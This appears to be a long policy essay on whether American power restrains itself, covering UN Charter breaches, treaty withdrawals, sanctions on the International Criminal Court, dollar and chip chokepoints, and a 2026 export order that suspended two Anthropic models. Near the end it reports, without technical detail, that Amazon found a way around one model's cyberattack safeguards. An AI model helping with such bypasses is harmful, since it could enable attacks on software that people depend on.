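His count understates China's use of force. Chinese and Vietnamese troops fought along their border for much of the 1980s, and in 1988 the Chinese navy killed 64 Vietnamese at Johnson South Reef in the Spratly Islands. China took Mischief Reef, which the Philippines also claims, in the mid-1990s, and has ignored a 2016 ruling by an international tribunal against most of its claims in the South China Sea. Twenty Indian soldiers died in a border clash with Chinese troops in 2020. China also regularly threatens Taiwan, and the UN Charter forbids threats of force as well as its use, though Taiwan's disputed legal status keeps these threats out of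 a simple count of attacks on sovereign states. None of these actions comes near the invasion of Iraq in scale.

China has shown restraint toward Taiwan partly because it was much weaker than the United States for most of this period, and the American navy stood between it and the places it most wanted. This doesn't explain all of China's restraint, because it could have attacked Mongolia, Laos or Nepal without meeting an American fleet, and it did not. Still, the bad American record does not make it obvious that a dominant China would behave better. We have more than thirty years of evidence about how a dominant United States behaves, and none about a dominant China since it became a modern great power.

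Wright's measure also treats very different acts alike. The 2020 air strike killed ten people and the invasion of Iraq led to hundreds of thousands of deaths, yet each counts as one breach. The intervention in Kosovo was illegal but probably left most Kosovars better off. The Libyan war began legally and ended badly. Many governments accepted the invasion of Afghanistan as self-defense, but it led to twenty years of fighting. The count also leaves out a government's treatment of its own people, such as China's mass detention of Uyghurs, although a hegemon might export its methods.

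For these reasons the count is weak evidence about benevolence. It is much better evidence about self-limitation, because a breach of the Charter means the United States did what it wanted despite a rule against it. Even someone who approves of all eight attacks should conclude that the Charter did not stop the United States when it was determined to act.

### The case for deep engagement

In *Don't Come Home, America* (2012), Stephen Brooks, G. John Ikenberry and William Wohlforth instead defend what they call deep engagement, which means keeping American alliances and troops in Europe, East Asia and the Persian Gulf, and using that position to support an open world economy. They argue that American protection deters attackers and also reduces the protected countries' need to arm. Japan, for example, does not need a huge navy or nuclear weapons while the United States guarantees its safety,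 so its neighbors have less to fear and less reason to arm.

Their defense begins with the absence of war between great powers since 1945, including the decades of American dominance. If only the United States has counted as a great power since 1991, such a war has been impossible by definition since then, but the claim is substantive if it also covers powers such as China, Russia, Japan and Germany, which fought one another repeatedly before 1945.

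The United States also has not annexed its weaker neighbors. It could have kept Iraqi oil fields or Panamanian territory but did not, and it handed over the Panama Canal on schedule at the end of 1999. Not every strong state shows this restraint. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and claimed four more Ukrainian regions in 2022. An American president's wish to annex Greenland weakens the argument without refuting it. He did not get the territory, but Denmark can no longer assume that an American president would never try to take it.

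Countries also joined the American side by choice. NATO grew from 16 members in 1991 to 32 in 2024, mostly because Eastern Europeans wanted protection from Russia. The American response to refusals is more revealing. The Philippine Senate voted in 1991 to end the American lease on Subic Bay, one of the largest US bases abroad, and the Americans left the following year. Turkey's parliament refused in 2003 to let American troops invade Iraq from Turkish soil, and the Pentagon had to change its plans. But when Iraq's parliament voted in January 2020 to expel foreign troops, Trump threatened sanctions and the troops stayed. An ally's refusal seems to work best when the United States can do without what it requested.

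The record on nuclear weapons is mixed too. American pressure and protection helped stop programs in South Korea and Taiwan, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons on their soil in the 1990s. North Korea built nuclear weapons despite American pressure. Libya surrendered its program in 2003, and eight years later NATO helped overthrow its ruler. North Korean officials have cited his overthrow as a reason to keep their own weapons. The Libyan intervention may have saved lives in Benghazi but made later disarmament deals harder elsewhere.

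A central disagreement is whether the wars were part of the strategy of deep engagement. Brooks, Ikenberry and Wohlforth regard Iraq as an exception that the strategy did not require. Toft and Kushi group deep engagement with strategies that include wars for regime change. The strategy's defenders are right that the United States could have protected Japan and Germany without invading Iraq. But if the war was unnecessary, then the alliances, institutions and open political system failed to prevent it. Calling Iraq an exception therefore helps defend the claim that American leadership does good, but weakens the claim that it limits itself.

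### The missing comparison

Monteiro concedes that the time since 1991 is too short to test theories like his, and that the United States never tried withdrawing, so there is no period of disengagement to compare with American dominance.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the long peace is weak evidence that American engagement reduced the risk of great-power war. Suppose the yearly chance of such a war was 0.3 percent with engagement and would have been 0.5 percent without it. Over 35 years, the chance of seeing no such war would be 90 percent with engagement and 84 percent without it. Peace was likely either way, so its occurrence barely helps us choose between the two rates. Yet if such a war would kill 50 million people, the difference of six percentage points means engagement prevented about 3 million expected deaths, which is in the same range as the whole Costs of War estimate.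 A critic who thinks engagement made no difference to the risk, or increased it by frightening Russia and China, would use the same method and find that it prevented no expected deaths or added to them.

Comparing what happened with the likely alternative is easier for single decisions. Without the 2003 invasion, Iraq would probably have had more inspections and a contained dictator who kept killing his opponents. That would probably have been less deadly than the war. Without NATO's intervention in Kosovo, there would probably have been more expulsions, though perhaps fewer in the first weeks. Critics of American power tend to have better evidence because they can point to particular wars, while its defenders rely on disasters that did not occur. The defenders may still be right, since a prevented disaster leaves nothing to count.

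American failures have also limited the use of force. Toft told Tufts Now (2023) that the strongest states won about nine in ten of their wars in the nineteenth century but only about half by 1950. Toft and Kushi think drones have already made war easier to accept by keeping Americans out of danger. If AI also restored the old odds of winning, it would remove another reason for caution, and a dominant United States might fight more often than it has since 1991.

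## How far the United States binds itself to treaties and courts

The UN Charter did not stop the United States from attacking other countries, but a ban on war is among the hardest rules for any great power to keep. Treaties also cover trade, climate, weapons and prisoners, where promises are usually much easier to keep. An American offer to share AI, or to let inspectors limit it, would be a promise of the same kind. Such a promise does not restrain a government if the country never makes it or if a later government takes it back.

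### Rules for everyone else

In *American Exceptionalism and Human Rights*, the historian Michael Ignatieff uses the word "exemptionalism" for the American habit of supporting international agreements only if they exempt Americans or American practices. A government can do this by attaching reservations to a treaty, signing but never ratifying it, or ratifying it but not complying. When the United States ratified the main UN treaty on civil and political rights in 1992, it reserved the right to execute people for crimes committed as minors. It took nearly forty years to ratify the Genocide Convention.

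A country can stay out of a treaty and still behave well. In 2005 the Supreme Court ended the execution of juvenile offenders, a limit the Senate had refused to accept from a treaty. Ignatieff thinks the United States complies with the treaties it has joined about as well as other democracies do, though its breaches matter more because it is so powerful.

The United States has been much less willing to obey international judges. In 1984 Nicaragua sued it at the International Court of Justice, the UN court for disputes between states, for arming rebels and mining Nicaraguan harbors. Three days before Nicaragua filed, the Reagan administration had tried to exclude Central American disputes from the court's jurisdiction, although the United States had promised in 1946 to give six months' notice of any such change. The judges took the case anyway, and the United States withdrew from the proceedings.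 It lost in 1986, paid nothing, and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. Nicaragua dropped its claim in 1991, under a new government that Washington preferred.

The United States sometimes follows the rules of a treaty it has not ratified. The Senate has never voted on the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention, but the American navy treats most of it as binding custom. In 1999 the Senate rejected a treaty banning all nuclear test explosions, by 51 votes to 48. The United States had stopped such tests in 1992, and the next five presidents chose not to resume them. When President Trump said in October 2025 that he wanted to start testing again, no treaty in force prohibited small underground tests.

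The United States helped to design the World Trade Organization's appeals body and later disabled it. New judges need the consent of every member, and Washington blocked all appointments from 2017 until, in December 2019, too few judges were left to hear a case. A government that loses in the first round can now stop the ruling from taking effect by filing an appeal that the body cannot hear. The Biden administration did this after losing a case about steel tariffs in 2022. The American complaints had some merit, since the judges often missed their deadlines and arguably invented obligations. But every other member could also block appointments, and only the United States used that power to shut the body down.

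The political scientist Andrew Moravcsik, in *Why Is U.S. Human Rights Policy So Unilateralist?*, doubts that an unusually inward-looking culture explains American reluctance over human rights treaties. He proposes four causes:

- A powerful country can get much of what it wants without tying itself down.
- A stable democracy has little need of foreign judges to protect it from dictatorship. When European governments drew up their human rights convention around 1950, Britain, the Netherlands and most of Scandinavia sided with Greece, Turkey, Spain and Portugal against mandatory enforcement.
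- American conservatives disagree with the international consensus about which rights people have.
- The American political system lets small groups block a treaty.

Power helps to explain which commitments the United States accepts. It cannot be the whole explanation, because presidents of both parties usually wanted to join the treaties the country stayed out of, and the Senate stopped them. Moravcsik points out that powerful states keep most of their influence in bodies where governments bargain, but lose it in court. The United States joined the International Monetary Fund, where it has enough votes to block major decisions, and NATO, where nothing passes without its consent. On this pattern, it might well join an AI standards body in which it had a veto, but would probably refuse an independent inspectorate that could close an American data center. A large AI lead would strengthen the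 first of Moravcsik's causes and would not weaken the others.

### The International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court in The Hague tries individuals for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and aggression. It has to defer to a country that genuinely investigates its own people, but otherwise it can try anyone, including an American, for crimes committed on a member's territory. Ignatieff therefore overstates what American negotiators secured in 1998 when he writes that they won guarantees that their soldiers and officials would never come before the court. The United States voted against the founding treaty because the court could try Americans. President Clinton signed it at the end of 2000, and the Bush administration withdrew the signature in 2002.

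In 2002, Congress passed the American Service-Members' Protection Act, which barred most cooperation with the International Criminal Court and restricted military aid to many of the court's member countries. Critics call it the Hague Invasion Act because it also authorized the president to use "all means necessary and appropriate" to free Americans and some allies from the court's custody. The US government then pressed dozens of other governments to promise never to hand over Americans to the court.

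The United States was more willing to accept the International Criminal Court's power over Sudanese, Libyans and Russians than over Americans, although none of the four governments had joined the court. It let the Security Council refer Darfur to the court in 2005, voted to refer Libya in 2011, and shared evidence of Russian crimes in Ukraine under President Biden.

The legal objection, as the law firm Willkie (2026) summarizes it, is that the court violates sovereignty by claiming authority over citizens of countries that never ratified its treaty. A treaty cannot bind a state that stays out, but the court's defenders answer that an American who commits a crime in France is already subject to French judges, and that France may delegate this power to an international court. This argument is persuasive for ordinary suspects but less clearly right for serving heads of government, whom customary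 law normally protects from foreign courts.

The United States has gone beyond refusing to join the International Criminal Court and has tried to stop other countries from running it. Trump first sanctioned the court's prosecutor in 2020, over an investigation that included American conduct in Afghanistan, and Biden lifted the sanctions in April 2021. In November 2024 the court issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defense minister. A bill to sanction the court failed in the Senate in January 2025, six votes short of the sixty it needed. Nine days later, Trump authorized new sanctions by executive order.

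| Date | Target of US sanctions |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | The prosecutor, Karim Khan |
| June 2025 | Four judges |
| August 2025 | Two judges and two deputy prosecutors |
| December 2025 | Two appeals judges |
| August 2026 | The court's president, Tomoko Akane, and a senior trial lawyer |
| October 2026 | The court itself |

JURIST's *US imposes sanctions on two ICC judges who rejected Israeli challenge* (2025) reports that the judges sanctioned in December had ruled against Israel, so Washington was punishing them for a ruling. The sanctions freeze any American assets the targets hold and largely cut them off from banking, because almost every international bank has close ties to the American financial system, according to The Express Tribune's *US sanctions ICC president, senior lawyer*. Sanctions also harmed others at the court. PBS's *Trump's sanctions on ICC's chief prosecutor have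 halted tribunal's work* reports that the court's lawyers warned American staff that they risked arrest if they went home to visit family, and that six senior officials left over the sanctions.

The October measures deny the court dollars, American financial services and American technology. They gave American companies and individuals six months to end their dealings with it. *'Piece by piece'* (Quell, 2026) quotes Secretary of State Marco Rubio's aim of "crippling its ability to operate against us". Eight allies, including Britain, Germany and Japan, objected in a joint statement, but the allies could do little more without risking their own companies. The EU has a "blocking statute" that forbids European firms to obey certain foreign sanctions, but the Dutch foreign minister called it the "nuclear option". By November he was still looking for a way to maintain the court's payments, which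 he found "challenging", according to The Hague Insider's *The Hague races to secure ICC payments as US sanctions deadline looms* (2026).

The sanction on Khan reached as far as his email. In May 2025, PBS carried an Associated Press report that Microsoft had canceled his address and he had moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft acknowledged "the disconnection of its sanctioned official" but denied ever suspending its services to the court. Its president, Brad Smith, repeated the denial, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. Microsoft later apologized to a British parliamentary committee for an inaccuracy in its evidence about the affair, but it maintains that the court decided which users had access, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*.

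In both accounts, Khan lost his mailbox because of the sanctions, but they differ over whether Microsoft or the court removed him. Either an American company enforced a presidential order against a British lawyer in the Netherlands, or the court cut off its own prosecutor, presumably to protect its contract. Both possibilities should worry foreign institutions that run on American software.

The court has since replaced Microsoft's office software with a German product, openDesk, and paid its staff months in advance, according to Nieuws.nl's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026). But the University of Reading's *ICC stops use of Microsoft* warns that the court may still depend on Microsoft, which helped build its system for managing evidence. ProcoliX, a Dutch cloud company, dropped the court for fear of American sanctions, according to CNews' *Америка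 бьет по Европе* (2026).

The October sanctions may have a loophole. The Russian state outlet Sputnik, citing a Dutch newspaper, reports in *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026) that the US Treasury issued a license the same day. The license supposedly lets American firms keep supplying the court with business software, with no end date. Sputnik is a poor source, and its report is hard to reconcile with the Associated Press account. If it is true, the court keeps its software only as long as the Treasury allows, which is close to Pettit's case of the slave with a kind master.

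American courts are the remaining hope of a legal limit. In July 2025, a federal judge in Maine ruled that the government could not use the sanctions order to punish two American human rights advocates for working with the International Criminal Court's prosecutor, because that probably violated their freedom of speech. Three of the International Criminal Court's judges are suing to overturn both their own sanctions and the order, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*. Their case will be harder to win because foreigners abroad have much weaker claims under the US Constitution.

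### Getting in and getting out

Under the Constitution, a treaty needs approval from two-thirds of the senators voting. In principle, the 34 senators from the seventeen smallest states, which have about 7 percent of the population, can block one. Presidents therefore make most international commitments as executive agreements, either on their own authority or with ordinary majorities in Congress. These agreements can bind the country under international law just as a treaty does. Presidents also make political commitments, which have no legal force.

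The Constitution does not mention leaving a treaty, and presidents have taken the power for themselves. *The Asymmetrical Nature of the U.S. Treaty* gives three examples in which neither house of Congress had any role: the end of the defense treaty with Taiwan, and George W. Bush's withdrawals from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and from a protocol on consular rights. Senator Barry Goldwater sued over the end of the Taiwan treaty, but in 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding who has the power to end a treaty, and it has not decided since.

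Congress has tried to protect one treaty from withdrawal by a president acting alone. A December 2023 law forbids a president to leave NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. Marco Rubio, then a senator, was one of its two main sponsors. Nobody knows whether the law would stop a president, because Justice Department lawyers argued in 2020 that Congress cannot restrict the president's power to withdraw from treaties.

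### Paris and Iran

The Obama administration designed the 2015 Paris climate agreement to avoid a Senate vote. At the last minute, its lawyers insisted on changing "shall" to "should" in the sentence on rich countries' emissions targets, since a binding target would probably have needed Senate approval. Obama joined on his own authority in 2016. Trump withdrew the United States in November 2020, Biden rejoined 107 days later, and Trump ordered a second withdrawal on his first day back in office in January 2025, which took effect a year later.

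All of this was legal, since the agreement allows members to leave. Trump had also told voters that he would withdraw. Withdrawing openly under a treaty's own terms is more honest than staying in and cheating, but that honesty did not help any government that had closed coal plants because it expected America to cut emissions too.

The nuclear deal with Iran, also from 2015, was only a political commitment. During the talks, 47 Republican senators wrote to Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke a deal "with the stroke of a pen". Under the deal, Iran shipped out almost all its enriched uranium, removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges and let inspectors in. In return, the United States and other powers lifted sanctions. Trump, the next president, withdrew in May 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the limits. He argued that the limits would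 expire too soon and did not cover missiles.

European governments stayed in the deal and used their blocking statute to protect trade with Iran. Their large companies left Iran anyway because they could not afford to lose the American market, which is a bad sign for the court in The Hague. Iran waited a year and then began to exceed the deal's limits. When Biden tried to revive the deal, Iranian negotiators asked for a guarantee that the next president would not leave again, which he could not give. Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched close to weapons grade by June 2025, when the United States bombed its nuclear sites.

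Moravcsik, writing before these events, found little evidence that American aloofness from human rights treaties harmed American foreign policy. Around the time of the Iraq War, The American Prospect argued the opposite, that double standards alienate the partners Washington needs. Moravcsik may have been right about treaties on how Americans treat other Americans, since foreigners lose little when the United States stays out of them. But the damage is fairly easy to see with Iran, where one of several obstacles to a new deal was that an American president's commitment could be relied on for four years at most.

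In January 2026 Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 international bodies, 31 of them connected to the UN. They include the 1992 climate convention, which the Senate had approved, so Senate approval does not stop a president from ordering withdrawal from a treaty. Only members of that convention can belong to the Paris agreement, so a future president would have to rejoin both, and lawyers disagree about whether that would take a new Senate vote. Trump had begun to dismantle USAID, the foreign aid agency, a year earlier. The Democrats' victory in the November 2026 midterms reversed none of this, because Congress cannot easily make a president rejoin what he has left.

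American rules on AI have proved just as easy to undo. Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025. Companies had planned around the order, as had foreign officials who hoped to base common standards on American testing.

A promise can also lapse without a change of president. In September 2025 the United States and Britain announced a technology deal covering AI and quantum computing. By February 2026 it was suspended, according to the chair of the British Business and Trade Committee in the transcript of *UK trade deal with the US, India and EU* (2026). A quantum industry representative told the committee that joint work on standards had become difficult because people were under instructions not to engage.

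### Do democracies keep their promises?

Political scientists who have studied this question with data on many countries mostly give a more favorable answer. In *Democratic States and Commitment in International Relations* (1996), Kurt Taylor Gaubatz asked whether changeable voters make democracies poor partners. He compared how long military alliances lasted, going back to the nineteenth century, and found that those between democracies outlived both mixed alliances and those between autocracies. But many of the democratic alliances date from the Cold War, when the members shared an enemy and an American protector, so it is hard to know how much democracy contributed.

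Charles Lipson argues in *Reliable Partners* (2003) that democracies have an advantage in making agreements because their politics are open, voters punish leaders who break promises, and their constitutions make major commitments slow to enter and slow to change. Partners can also anticipate changes of government. On this view, the Senate's two-thirds requirement for treaties is useful, since a treaty that can win 67 votes probably has support in both parties.

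The most relevant test is *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (2009), by Brett Ashley Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel. It examines whether governments were more likely to break or abandon alliances early after a new leader took office who depended on different social groups from his predecessor, such as labor unions instead of business. Autocracies were more likely to do so, but in democracies such a change made no significant difference. This is encouraging because it suggests that democratic institutions keep foreign commitments steady even when a new leader wants different things.

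Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch disagreed in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies* (2004). They found that democracies were less likely to join their allies when war came. Both findings could be correct, because an alliance can last for decades without a war to test it.

All this research concerns alliances, which usually have formal texts and wide support. The Paris and Iran agreements had neither Senate approval nor majority support from the opposing party. A promise to share AI would probably be more like those agreements than like NATO, at least at first, because it would be quicker to make without the Senate. The studies also average over many countries, most of them much weaker than the United States and more exposed to retaliation if they break their word.

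### The commitments that lasted

NATO has lasted through fourteen American presidents since 1949, including one who has repeatedly questioned it. The 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons is still in force. Ronald Reagan campaigned against giving up the Panama Canal, but as president he kept to the treaties Jimmy Carter had signed, and the handover went ahead.

The United States has a mixed record of keeping to weapons limits. It left the treaty limiting missile defenses in 2002 and, after years of Russian cheating, the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019. New START, which capped each side at 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads, lasted through Trump's first term and expired in February 2026. The best precedent for an AI limit may be the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States ratified it in 1997, let international inspectors in, and finished destroying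 its declared stockpile in 2023, having kept the commitment under five presidents. But its generals no longer much wanted chemical weapons, and they are expected to want advanced AI.

Most of these commitments had Senate approval and supporters in both parties, and they gave Americans benefits they would miss. Ikenberry's theory predicts that commitments become harder to leave as people build their plans around them. NATO fits this theory well, but the climate convention fits it badly, since it had 34 years to become hard to leave. American industry did not depend on the convention as American generals depend on European bases.

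### What turnover does to an AI promise

If the government had a 20 percent chance of abandoning a given policy in each presidential term, a promise to share AI with poorer countries would have a 33 percent chance of lasting five terms (0.8⁵). So would a policy of using AI to spy on allies. The frequent changes of government that make American promises less credible also make American abuses less permanent.

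There are examples of the second effect. Biden ended the first sanctions on the International Criminal Court within three months of taking office. Obama banned the CIA's brutal interrogation methods on his second full day as president, and in 2015 Congress wrote the ban into law with votes from both parties. Trump said during the 2016 campaign that he would bring back waterboarding, but he did not. By then, revoking Obama's executive order would not have been enough, and he would have had to persuade Congress to repeal the statute. The same party has ruled China since 1949, so a foreign government with a grievance against Beijing has less hope that a change of government will resolve it, although it may also find Beijing's promises steadier.

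The two effects probably won't balance exactly. A country that closes its own AI laboratories in return for access to American models may need a decade to rebuild them if a new president cuts it off, whereas Iran could restart its centrifuges. Such a country would do better to keep some capacity of its own and ask for benefits that Washington can't easily take back, such as chips on its own soil or models whose weights it holds. It would also want the Senate's approval, which has some value even though a president can override it.

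When a new president reverses a policy, that also mostly helps people whose harm can still be undone. The next president could unfreeze a judge's bank account, but that would not restart a trial whose witnesses have died. And if a government used its AI lead to stay in office, there would be no new president to reverse its policies.

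## American control of financial and technological chokepoints

The United States could hurt the International Criminal Court and drive European companies out of Iran because almost every large bank needs dollars. The dollar system is a chokepoint, a part of a network that others need and one state can close. The US government also controls chokepoints in advanced chips and AI models, and in June 2026 it used one to cut the whole world off from two models for more than two weeks.

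### How a network gets a hub

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how ordinary business decisions can create chokepoints without anyone intending it, and how governments later use them to watch or coerce other states. A network consists of nodes, such as banks, and the ties between them. A newcomer gains most by linking to the nodes that already have the most ties, so those nodes gain still more ties until a few become hubs. Sending everything through a hub is also cheaper than connecting every node to every other node.

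Their main example is SWIFT, the service banks use to send each other payment instructions. In the early 1970s the New York bank now called Citibank was developing its own messaging system. Competitors in America and Europe feared depending on it, so they founded SWIFT as a cooperative in 1973 and put its headquarters near Brussels. SWIFT grew from about 500 users in 1977 to some 11,000 in more than 200 countries by 2016, and became a much bigger chokepoint than the one the banks had founded it to avoid.

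Leaving a hub is hard. Eleven thousand institutions form about 60 million possible pairs. If a tenth of the institutions left together to start a rival service, it could connect only about 1 percent of those pairs. Each bank therefore stays as long as it expects the others to stay, even if they would all prefer a different service.

A government with legal power over a hub can collect the information that passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It can also bar someone from the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. In 1992, SWIFT refused to share its records with an international body that fights money laundering. After the September 11 attacks, the US Treasury issued subpoenas, and SWIFT, which kept a copy of its data in Virginia, complied.

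The government also needs a domestic agency with the legal power to give the hub orders, and laws that do not forbid those orders. In 2019 Farrell and Newman thought the United States could watch internet traffic through American companies but had no institutions for cutting other countries off. Presidents from Clinton to Obama had committed the government to an open internet, partly because openness was good for American business. On this account, American law and habit did limit American power, but a later government could change both.

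### Cutting off Iran's banks

In early 2012 a private American group urged SWIFT to expel Iran's banks, and a Senate committee approved language that would have let the government punish SWIFT if it refused. The EU, which had its own worries about Iran's nuclear program, banned SWIFT in March from serving the banks on its sanctions list. SWIFT disconnected them, including Iran's central bank. Iran's negotiators made reconnection a priority, and it became part of the 2015 nuclear deal. The US and the EU both had power over SWIFT and agreed to use that power, and this financial coercion helped bring inspectors into Iran without a war.

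In 2018 the United States left the Iran nuclear deal and threatened SWIFT again, this time against European objections. SWIFT cut off key Iranian banks and said it was protecting the stability of the financial system. Farrell and Newman thought Washington might have had difficulty acting alone in 2012 if the EU had opposed it, because SWIFT is mainly in Europe. But the banks that own SWIFT need dollars, which gave the United States leverage over them that Belgian law could not remove. Britain, France and Germany set up a separate channel for trade with Iran in 2019, but it completed only one transaction before closing in 2023.

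Shared control of the hub did not place an outside limit on American power here, even though either side could refuse, because the Europeans depended on a second hub that Washington controlled alone.

### From dollars to chips

Export rules normally cover goods that leave the country. The American "foreign direct product rule" also covers some goods that companies make abroad with American technology, software or machinery. A factory in Taiwan that uses American machines to make a chip for a Chinese customer may need a license from Washington, even if the chip never enters the United States. The Commerce Department used the rule against Huawei in 2020, and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, stopped supplying it. In October 2022 the Biden administration extended the approach to AI chips for any buyer in China.

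Washington had to bargain with allies that controlled their own chokepoints. A December 2024 rule on foreign-made chipmaking tools exempted the Netherlands and Japan because they had adopted similar controls.

Most countries had nothing comparable to bargain with. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published its AI diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three groups.

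| Countries | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|
| The United States and 18 allies and partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan | Few restrictions |
| Most of the world, including India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland | A default national cap of about 50,000 high-end chips through 2027, with ways to get more |
| China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes | Almost none |

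Ten EU members were in the first group and seventeen in the second, although goods move freely between them. The rule was meant to stop China from obtaining chips through third countries and to keep the largest data centers in America or its close allies. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* quotes the administration's explanation that the rule "would have stifled American innovation". The Commerce Department also thought it insulting to put dozens of friendly countries in a second tier.

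That criticism was fair, and chip companies had lobbied hard for the change. But before it, a government in the second group could at least look up its cap and plan around it. Afterward, it had to negotiate with an administration that preferred separate deals.

The Commerce Department can also require a single company to get a license by sending it an "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately and without public notice. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) mentions that Nvidia received such letters in 2025 over sales to China. One sent that April stopped exports of its H20 chip. The administration had reversed course by July, and in August it agreed to license the sales in return for 15 percent of the revenue, a payment that did not reduce any risk the chip posed to national security.

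### The order of June 12

Anthropic released two versions of one model on June 9, 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organizations, for finding flaws in their own software. According to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and nobody had objected. On the evening of June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning.

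Officials spent hours on Friday, June 12, trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., by the company's account, they gave it 90 minutes and mentioned a national security threat without describing it. At 5:21 p.m. a letter arrived from the Commerce Department requiring a license before any foreign national could use either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

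According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter contained no details of the security concern. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that weekend that officials had asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and had acted reluctantly when he refused. *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026) mentions a report that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the technique, though it was unclear what evidence they had.

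Anthropic replied that Amazon's technique was narrow and had exposed only routine abilities. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model Anthropic later tested, including Kimi K2.7 from a Chinese lab, could reproduce the single working attack in Amazon's report. If so, the order denied foreigners an ability they could get from a Chinese model. However, these were the company's own tests, and they covered only one technique. Anthropic also describes Mythos as better at exploiting software flaws than any other model and nearly all human experts, so an official could reasonably worry that another technique would expose more dangerous abilities.

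The choice of whom to exclude is harder to defend. Anthropic had already barred users in China, so the people who newly lost access were mostly in friendly countries. A ban on all foreigners makes it harder for a Chinese hacker to pose as a British customer, but a hacker who can pose as British can probably pose as American.

The legal basis was also doubtful. One of the rules that the department cited concerns military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls its use against every foreigner in the world "without precedent". The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that access to Fable is hard to classify as an export because customers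 receive its answers but never the model. The government could respond that someone with enough answers can train a copy (distillation). But under the same rules, giving a foreigner in the United States a program's machine-readable code does not count as an export, even though engineers can sometimes work out the original code from it. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) nevertheless found the government's legal theory at least plausible on its face.

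### Nobody to appeal to

No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 and dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Justia's *§4821. Administrative procedure* (2024) exempts most export-control decisions from the law that normally requires agencies to invite public comment and lets people challenge agencies in court. A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or goes beyond the statute, but such a case usually takes far longer than the June order lasted.

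Other departments had no formal say either. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review license applications, but the letters that impose the license requirement do not need their approval. The State Department, which deals with allies, therefore had no right to be heard on an order that cut off all of them. Kessler said the government had made its own assessment of the risk and had not simply acted on a phone call.

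The company had a few hours to argue its case before the order, but foreign users got no warning. A British hospital that relied on Fable got no hearing beforehand, and no one in Washington had to listen to it afterward.

On June 26 the Commerce Department restored access to Mythos for selected American organizations that defend critical infrastructure, including their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. On June 30 it withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to help test them, and computing power for research. It also said it was still coordinating with officials on which other American and foreign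 partners could have Mythos, so officials kept an informal say after the legal requirement ended.

### The security case

Some government should be able to stop the release of a dangerous model quickly. A company has commercial reasons to play down a flaw, and a hacker can copy a working technique long before an agency finishes months of public comment. Amodei also wants a government to have this power. A proposal published in War on the Rocks would require independently validated findings and a written decision for any restriction. The restriction would lapse if officials missed their deadlines, and courts would review it. This system could have stopped Fable if the danger was real, but it would have required the government to prove the danger.

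The argument for chip controls on China is stronger still, because the chips that train a chatbot can also train systems for finding targets or breaking into networks. Chips are also easier to track because they are physical objects, and R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*, Matthew Ferren, formerly of the Defense Department, calls for tighter chip controls on China but wide access to American models for allies. He wants defenders everywhere to repair their software before China's models catch up. By that reasoning, the June order wasted more than two weeks of a short head start.

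Using a chokepoint can also do less harm than bombing. The SWIFT ban of 2012 harmed Iranians who had no say in the nuclear program, but a war over the program would have been worse. Presidents are likely to overuse chokepoints, though, because they can use them by signing an order, without risking any soldiers.

### Pax Silica and the August letter

The US also wants to stop its partners from using other countries' hubs. Its supply-chain pact, Pax Silica, began as a voluntary club. In August 2026 Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter to the 35 countries that had signed the related AI declaration in June. *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the letter: "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." Members would share investment opportunities, but a country could not be a member if it joined China's rival AI organization, which Xi Jinping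 launched in July. Kazakhstan was the only country in both groups.

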